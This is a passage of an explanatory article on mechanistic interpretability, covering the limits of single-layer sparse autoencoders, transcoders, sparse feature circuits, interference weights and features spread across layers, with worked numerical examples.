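# Limits of single-layer sparse autoencoders: computation spread over layers and heads, and the effect of dictionary width

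## What does a sparse autoencoder show about one layer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites the list of numbers that the language model produces at one place in its network as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of the entries have a plain description, such as "text in Arabic script", which the original numbers seldom have. SAEs are now a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. But an SAE covers only one of the many places where a language model computes, and a researcher chooses the size of its dictionary. Both facts limit what the dictionary can reveal.

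### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information to each other through it.

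Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the other tokens it can draw on, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current token's stream. The heads of one layer work in parallel and their outputs add up. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and if we leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, then

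$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention heads have added their part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this equation: the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus every attention output and every MLP output so far. A sum keeps no record of its terms. Two layers that each add half of a vector leave the same stream behind as one layer that adds all of it.

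The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore estimated in 2021 that, at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the 25 layers before it have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they communicate through the stream with about as many neurons in the 25 layers after it.

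### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

It is often hard to interpret a neural network by looking at the text that activates each neuron, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it takes part in several unrelated functions.

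The best-known explanation is superposition. A feature here means a property that the model itself represents, such as a passage being in French. The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can thus represent far more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate some interference, meaning that a readout of one feature picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

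The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work it through. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently, and store both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. To read them back, use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ gives $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives $f_2$. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because $1 - 1 = 0$ looks exactly like the absence of both. That happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that the readout recovers is

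$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 99% when each feature is present 1% of the time, but only 57% when each is present 30% of the time. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. Superposition pays, in other words, when features are sparse and something nonlinear cleans up the interference.

A network can learn this arrangement on its own during training. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five synthetic features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions like $f_1$ and $f_2$ above. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

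Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, a constraint that rules out superposition.

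### How the dictionary works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to find that set. Neuroscientists posed this problem, called sparse dictionary learning, for natural images in the 1990s. Two teams drew wide attention to it for language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken's team worked on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of neuron activity. Both teams found the entries easier to interpret than single neurons. Both teams also built on earlier work. Cunningham and colleagues drew on SAE research by Lee Sharkey and others,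 and noted that Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to all residual-stream layers of a model at once in 2021. By 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers,

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

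Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, $f$ is a list of $M$ numbers that are mostly zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Each entry of $f$ is the activity of one latent. A latent has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which detects it, and a decoder direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction. Until someone tests it, a latent is only a candidate for a feature of the model. The number of latents, $M$, is the dictionary's width, and the average number of latents active on a token is its L0.

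Training adjusts the matrices to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term is the sum of the sizes of the latents' activities, and $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty without making any latent inactive, by halving every activity and doubling the length of every decoder direction.

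A miniature shows the trade. Take activations with two dimensions and a dictionary of width three, with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. Let the encoder directions be the same, the encoder bias $-0.05$ for every latent, the decoder bias zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. Now encode $x = (-1.0, 1.5)$:

| Latent | Encoder direction · x | After the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
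| 1 | −1.00 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 + 1.20 = 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | −0.65 | 0 |

One latent is active, so the decoder returns $1.75 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (-1.05, 1.40)$. The copy is off by $(0.05, 0.10)$, a squared error of 0.0125. The penalty is $0.1 \times 1.75 = 0.175$, so the loss is 0.1875. An activity of 1.80 would have reduced the error to 0.01 but raised the loss to 0.19. The penalty therefore pushes the latent's activity below its best-fitting value, an effect known as shrinkage. Activating latent 1 as well would have reduced the error, but by less than it added to the penalty.

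Most later designs try to remove shrinkage. The ReLU design sets negative inputs to zero and relies on the penalty to make latents sparse. The TopK design of Gao and colleagues keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token, so the researcher sets L0 directly and the loss needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU design, which gives each latent a learned threshold. It sets the latent to zero below that threshold and leaves it unchanged above. It also penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. Removing shrinkage can make an SAE's copy much more accurate. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) refitted the activities of small SAEs after training, and the activities rose by 22.5% in the penalised design but barely changed in the TopK design. But better copies have not meant clearer latents.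 Rajamanoharan and colleagues found randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries about equally easy to interpret.

Before any of this a researcher has to pick a site, the place in the network where the activations come from. Three are usual:

- the residual stream at some layer, which holds everything that the layers so far have added;
- the MLP output, which is what one MLP adds;
- the attention output, which is what the heads of one layer add together.

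Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained separate SAEs, each with about 131,000 latents, at all three sites after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE describes only its own site.

### What a latent can be evidence for

Suppose an SAE contains a latent that is active on Arabic text. Concluding from this that we understand how the model handles Arabic would combine three claims that need different evidence.

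- *The property can be read from the activations.* An observer who has the vector can tell that the text is Arabic.
- *The model uses it.* If the information were missing, the model's output would change.
- *We know the steps that compute it.* We can say how the heads and MLPs get from the input to "this is Arabic", and from there to the next token.

Only the last of these describes a mechanism. Shi and colleagues divide claims more finely, into six grades. Their top grade is a useful standard, since it requires an account to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

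Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic latent. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. This is good evidence that Arabic script is readable from the neuron activity. To test whether the model used this information, they set the latent to zero and ran the rest of the model, a procedure called ablation. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, so it was using what the latent had picked up. Neither test shows how the attention heads and the MLP's input weights produced that pattern of neuron activity.

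A latent can match a feature's direction and still have no effect when ablated. Bal built a toy network whose true features were known and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction lay close to it, ignoring the sign. In a well-trained SAE, ablating the matching latent had no effect for 2 of 22 recovered features, because the latent never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, this happened for 17 of 22. Part of the cause is the opposed pair from the example above. Since $f_1$ and $f_2$ lie on one line, a comparison that ignores the sign matches the latent for $f_1$ to $f_2$ as well, but the latent fires only for $f_1$. In five such pairs, ablating the silent latent had no effect, but steering along its direction still changed the output. Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, in the same way. Of the 83 concepts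 tested, seven were recovered and one of those was inert, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

The loss contains only $x$, $\hat{x}$ and $f$. No term measures whether a latent corresponds to a property that a person could name, so readable latents are a by-product of training. The loss also omits the model's output, which is why Bricken and colleagues warned that latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the network's function. Nor does it include the model's weights or its activity at any other site, so it does not represent the steps of the computation.

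A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct a layer's activations perfectly and still reveal no structure in them. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could do this by having an entry for each activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

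This leaves two questions about any SAE result. The first is how much of a mechanism stays hidden when the dictionary covers a single site but the computation is spread over many layers and heads. Researchers have responded with transcoders, which approximate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing its output, and with crosscoders, which share one dictionary among several layers. The second is how the dictionary's width affects the latents it learns. A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but it can also split one latent into several narrower ones (feature splitting), or leave a general latent inactive on cases that a more specific latent has taken over (feature absorption). The loss rewards better reconstruction at a given sparsity, but researchers can't use it to determine which width matches the model's features.

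## Why does a list of features not explain how they are computed?

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and both work perfectly. The researcher now has a list of the features that enter the MLP and a list of the features that leave it, but still doesn't know how the MLP computes the output features from the input features. That computation is carried out by the MLP's neurons and weights, which neither SAE describes.

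### Two dictionaries and no rule between them

A latent's direction usually involves many neurons. When a latent before the MLP becomes active, it changes the input to all those neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its total input. How much a neuron responds to the latent therefore depends on what else contributes to that total, so the effect of one latent on another depends on the rest of the input.

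Three neurons are enough to show this. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activities of two latents before the MLP, and let the activity of a latent after it be

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-2b).$$

Now hold $a$ at 1 and vary $b$:

| $b$ | Active neurons | $g$ | Slope of $g$ in $a$ | Fall in $g$ on setting $a$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
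| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single number describes the effect of $a$ on $g$. In the middle row, two common ways of measuring the effect, multiplying $a$ by the slope and ablating $a$, give different results. This example is also simpler than a real MLP, which has thousands of neurons.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate the practical problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that a latent for Polish surnames helped to activate a later latent. That experiment cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether there are texts in which the Polish latent is active and the later one is not. Averaging over many texts shows a general tendency, but not which connections mattered in a particular text.

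### Circuits made from many dictionaries

One response is to accept that the effects depend on the input, and to measure them on the inputs of interest. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. At each site they wrote the activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

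where $f_i$ is the activity of latent $i$, $v_i$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is a constant, and the error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Because the equation is exact, the model's output does not change. Each latent and each error can now serve as a node in a graph of the model's computation, and a circuit is a small set of nodes that accounts for some behaviour.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the correct verb is "does", not "do", because the subject is "athlete". They paired each sentence with one whose subject differed in number, and $m$ measured the model's preference for one verb form over the other. They used gradients to estimate how much $m$ would change if a node took its value from the paired sentence, and kept the nodes with the largest effects.

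They then scored each circuit $C$ by setting every node outside it to its average value:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference. On average across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The scores leave out the first layers, where nodes often respond to particular words that the test sentences may not contain.

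The circuit they interpreted for sentences like the one about the athlete scored much lower. To keep the labelling manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. Those nodes scored 0.21, which means they account for only about a fifth of the model's preference. The labels describe a sensible method for that part. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause in between and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause, where the model has to predict the verb.

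Later work has also weakened the comparison with neurons. Marks and colleagues called any coordinate of an activation vector a "neuron", so for an MLP they tested its outputs rather than its hidden neurons, where the nonlinearity acts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with the hidden neurons and found circuits about 100 times smaller than those made from MLP outputs. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, matching SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. So the agreement test no longer shows that latents make smaller circuits than neurons do. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. But the new method holds each nonlinearity at the value it takes on the given input, so it too describes the model's behaviour on chosen sentences rather than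 a general rule.

### What the error nodes carry

The errors in the Pythia-70M circuits made up only 1–15% of the variance of the activations, but Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that any circuit could reach. Removing those of the MLPs and attention layers did less damage.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the model's loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although all three missed a similar share of the variance. They suggest that this is because one layer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in that output changes the stream only slightly, while an error in the residual stream affects everything that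 the earlier layers pass on.

An error node is a whole vector, so it can contain both features for which the dictionary has no latent and mistakes in the strength or direction of latents it does have. If a path in the graph runs through an error node, we know that something influential passed through it but not what it was. A circuit that keeps every error node can score well while its latents explain little, which is why Marks and colleagues reported scores with and without the error nodes. They also noticed that error nodes tended to have a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs.

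### Transcoders put the rule in the weights

Sparse feature circuits still have to pass through the original MLP to get from one latent to the next. A transcoder replaces the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

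$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Two other groups had proposed the idea under different names, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to test it thoroughly. They showed that transcoders in different layers have a simple connection if we again ignore layer normalisation. We write $d_i$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ in an early layer's transcoder, and $e_j$ for the encoder direction of latent $j$ in a later one.

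1. Latent $j$ has the activity $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x' + b_j)$, where $x'$ is the residual stream that enters the later MLP. If $j$ is active, the ReLU changes nothing, so the activity is simply $e_j \cdot x' + b_j$.
2. The stream $x'$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The dot product therefore splits into one term for each component, and the early MLP's term is $e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$.
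3. If the early transcoder is accurate, we can replace $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ with $\sum_i z_i d_i$ plus a constant.

Latent $i$ therefore contributes

$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{the same for every input}}.$$

If $z_i$ doubles, the contribution doubles regardless of the other latents' values, unlike in the three-neuron example, where the effect of $a$ changed with $b$. The second factor depends only on the weights, so a researcher can, without running the model on any text, list every early latent that could raise or lower $j$.

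The formula assumes that $j$ is active and that the transcoder approximates the MLP well, and it covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues extend it to routes through attention heads, but they treat the attention weights as fixed, so their method can trace what a head carries from one token to another but cannot explain why the head attends to the source token.

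The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small by choosing a latent in layer 8 and working out what it detects without looking at any text. One of its inputs was a layer-6 latent whose strongest fixed connections came from a latent for Eastern European surnames and a latent for English ones. The layer-6 latent therefore evidently detects surnames in general, which an experiment on a single Polish name could not have shown. Other inputs came from latents for years, opening brackets and semicolons. The researchers guessed that the layer-8 latent detects semicolons between academic citations, and confirmed this by looking at the texts that activated it most.

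A second case shows how approximation can lose some of a model's behaviour. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns more probability to numbers above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 contributes much of this effect. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only a few transcoder latents in that layer, or only a few neurons, and compared how well each preserved the behaviour. The latents did better when fewer than 24 units were kept. The 24th latent raised the probability of all years about equally and made the result much worse. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP.

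### Do transcoders lose accuracy?

Comparisons of transcoders with SAEs disagree. The usual test replaces an MLP's output with the dictionary's approximation of it and measures how much the language model's loss rises. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and that the gap seemed to widen in larger models. But they chose the learning rate to suit the transcoders.

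Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B, where their transcoders raised the loss more than their SAEs did at the same L0. They suggested that transcoders might not scale as well to larger or newer models, that JumpReLU might help SAEs more, that other training details might differ, or that one of the two teams might have made an error in its code.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) used the TopK design and added a third method, the skip transcoder. Its output includes an extra linear term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, which is never sparse. The table gives the percentage increase in the model's loss.

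| Model | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Plain transcoders also did worse than SAEs here. Pythia's MLPs are the same simple type as GPT-2's, so the newer type of MLP in Gemma 2 cannot be the whole explanation. The training method is a more likely cause. However, the plain transcoder's loss also went up when it had more latents, which suggests some of these runs were not well tuned.

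The skip transcoder did better than the SAE in every row. A plain transcoder with 32 active latents can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 independent directions, while an MLP can respond along many more. The skip term supplies the other directions through a large dense matrix, which Paulo and colleagues left for others to interpret, so part of the computation moves out of the latents.

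The evidence on readability favours transcoders more clearly. Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, the predictions were 70.2% accurate for SAEs, 78.7% for transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 latents of each kind by hand and found 41 interpretable in a transcoder, compared with 38 in an SAE trained on the MLP's inputs.

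SAE and transcoder losses are also not fully comparable, because an SAE on the MLP's output reads the same vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute that vector from the MLP's input. A somewhat higher loss may be acceptable in exchange for a description of the computation. Researchers now tend to publish both SAEs and transcoders. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, which provides both for Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

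### The right output by the wrong method

A transcoder can predict every output of an MLP correctly and still compute those outputs differently, which makes it a false account of how the model gets from one vector to another. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) constructs a case in which this happens. SAEs don't carry this risk because an SAE only describes a vector, and even an awkward description is still true of that vector.

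The model to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons for each number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input number is usually zero, and otherwise lies at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns the same two neurons for each number. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again in the training data. The transcoder developed a new latent that responds to $p$ and outputs $p$:

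$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The model does not treat $p$ specially, so this latent describes a mechanism that does not exist. It appears because it gives the correct output with one active latent, whereas the model's own method needs three. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent's activity on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, which produces the output $(1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$.

The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the third number falls from 1 to 0.9, the true output is $(1, 1, 0.9, 0, \ldots)$. The new latent's activity also falls to 0.9, so on its own it outputs $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder therefore represents the first output as depending on the third input, a dependence that doesn't exist in the model.

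Olah found that these latents appear when the data repeat and the training rewards sparsity, and that the product of the repetition and the sparsity pressure determines how strongly they appear. He tried to fix this by penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian (the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input) and the model's. This removed the false latent almost completely but left some of the others slightly distorted. The fix may not carry over directly to language models, because superposition adds small slopes to the Jacobian that a transcoder should not copy. A transcoder can also match the slopes artificially by using latents that have large weights but are barely active.

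Olah calls the results preliminary, and they come from a toy model. Each transcoder also has to reproduce the output of its own layer, which limits how far a set of transcoders can depart from the model's computation. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But a transcoder can match its layer's output well and still use steps that the layer does not, and the training loss favors such steps whenever they are sparser.

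### Storing features is easier than computing them

An SAE's dictionary lists features that a layer stores, but a layer can store far more features than it can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved this for several families of logical tasks in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In one of them, a network receives on-or-off features and must compute $m'$ new ones, each of which is on when both inputs in a particular pair are on.

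Their argument counts the possible tasks, each of which is a choice of $m'$ pairs. A network design that can handle every task needs a different parameter setting for each, and telling that many settings apart takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. If the network consists of a few square matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, $n$ neurons provide on the order of $n^2$ bits, so the network needs at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Only storing the $m'$ features can take as few as about $\log m'$ neurons when few features are active at once.

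For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,500 neurons to compute them and about 20 to store them. Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to the lower bound, so the number of neurons needed is not much higher. The bound applies to a design that must handle any task in the family, and a particular task with a regular pattern may need fewer neurons. Still, the bound means that the number of features found in a layer is a poor guide to how many of them the layer computes.

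Finding a feature in the activations is also weak evidence that the network learned to compute it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that an MLP with suitable random weights makes every pairwise combination of its input features approximately readable. A probe for "A and B" can therefore succeed on a network that never learned to compute that combination.

The same survey describes a dispute over whether a trained network computed more features than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the design had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the task, and that the advantage disappeared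 without it. The low loss alone therefore could not show whether the network was computing in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixture and found that the network again handled only half of the features under the usual squared error. When they penalised large errors more heavily, the network learned to share neurons between features, using five to seven for each feature.

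### Interference in the weights

The fixed factor $d_i \cdot e_j$ would have a problem even with a perfect set of features and a faithful transcoder. This factor is a virtual weight, the effective connection between two features, calculated by multiplying the directions and matrices between them. If the features overlap, their connections overlap too, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted part interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

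In the pentagon from the toy models of superposition, for example, five features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced 72° apart. The network's only task is to pass each feature on unchanged, so ideally each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. Its actual virtual weights are 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. Someone reading these weights would conclude that some features strongly suppress others, even though the features are unrelated.

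In this example the real weights are at least the largest. Olah and colleagues also trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions on a more complicated task. Its real weights and interference overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate them. They suggest two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the actual weight and the weight the network would have if it had room for every feature. The other is any weight whose removal does not increase the network's loss. Both take too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model.

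In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight can only make the predictions worse. This example does not depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the weight runs directly from an input token to an output token.

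Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But a person still could not read the resulting model. The weights with a moderate effect included both helpful and harmful ones, and nearly half of a random sample of all the weights helped at least slightly. The researchers estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, which is still about 8 million weights for a single-layer model.

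Olah and colleagues write that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph traces how latents influence one another on a single prompt, so it cannot include a connection between two latents that are never active together. However, the graph explains only that prompt.

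## What happens when a feature spans several layers?

A set of transcoders has one dictionary for each MLP, so it suits computations in which each step happens in one layer. Models may not work this way. A feature can be present at many layers for at least three reasons:

- *Persistence.* One layer writes the feature, and it stays in the residual stream because no later layer cancels it.
- *Amplification.* One layer writes the feature weakly, and a later layer detects it and adds more of it.
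- *Joint production.* Several layers each compute part of the feature from the same earlier information, without needing each other's output.

Joint production is also called cross-layer superposition. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a reason to expect it in transformers. A later layer receives the previous layer's input plus that layer's output. If it makes little use of that output, the two layers effectively work in parallel. A model with more layers than a computation has steps could then split a single step between the two layers.

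Some trained models tolerate parallel layers. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) describes a 32-layer model in which layers 17 to 27 ran side by side, so that none of them received the others' output. The model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose by 3.1 points. Running consecutive layers in pairs did only minor damage, even over long stretches of the model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the later steps of arithmetic problems did not use more depth, as they should if layers built on each other's results. Neither result shows that parallel layers write parts of the same feature, because the layers could be doing unrelated work.

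### Two MLPs and one direction

Suppose that a feature has the direction $v$, of length 1, and that the model needs $1.0\,v$ in the residual stream to use it. Two MLPs, A and a later one B, can supply this amount in each of the three ways:

| Case | A writes | B writes | Stream after B | B writes if we remove A's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Amplification | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
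| Joint production | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Suppose an SAE has a latent that detects $v$, with a threshold of 0.6 to keep out interference from overlapping features. If A and B each write 0.5, the latent doesn't activate in an SAE on either layer's output. In an SAE on the stream after B, it has an activation of 1.0 and reconstructs the feature exactly. But its activation there is the same in all three rows of the table, so it doesn't show which layer wrote the feature.

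The latent is inactive at both MLPs because its input at each one is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it would be active at both sites, and each SAE would reconstruct its share of the feature. The researcher would then have two accurate dictionaries with one latent each, and no sign that the two latents are halves of one feature. Spreading a feature over layers therefore hides its origin but doesn't necessarily cause reconstruction error, so a low error is not evidence that the feature came from the layer where the SAE found it.

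Amplification and joint production give identical numbers at every site unless someone intervenes on the model, so they differ only in the last column. When A's output is missing, B still writes its half in joint production but writes nothing in amplification.

Theory doesn't yet establish how much a model could gain by dividing features across layers. The bounds on how many features fit into a layer assume a single representation of known width, and Shi and colleagues found no published bound for features that several layers represent jointly.

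### The same latents at many layers

Persistence is the easiest of these to observe. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most features of the residual stream changed relatively little from layer to layer. SAEs trained separately on each layer will therefore learn many of the same directions. Pairing up these copies afterwards is not always easy. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matched latents between neighbouring layers by comparing their weights, and accurate matching became harder once more than 100 latents were active at a time.

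Latents with similar directions at two layers tend to have similar meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically written descriptions of matched latents and found an average similarity of 0.682 for the pairs with the best-matched directions and 0.157 for the pairs with the worst. However, the best-matched pairs were overwhelmingly latents for a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Matt". A latent that only restates the current token can persist across layers without any layer computing anything new, so these pairs are weak evidence about features that the model has to compute.

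If features persist across layers, one dictionary should be able to represent the residual stream at every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained such a dictionary on each of several models, mainly from the Pythia family. They treated the vector at each layer as a separate training example, so each latent had the same direction at every layer. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active at later ones.

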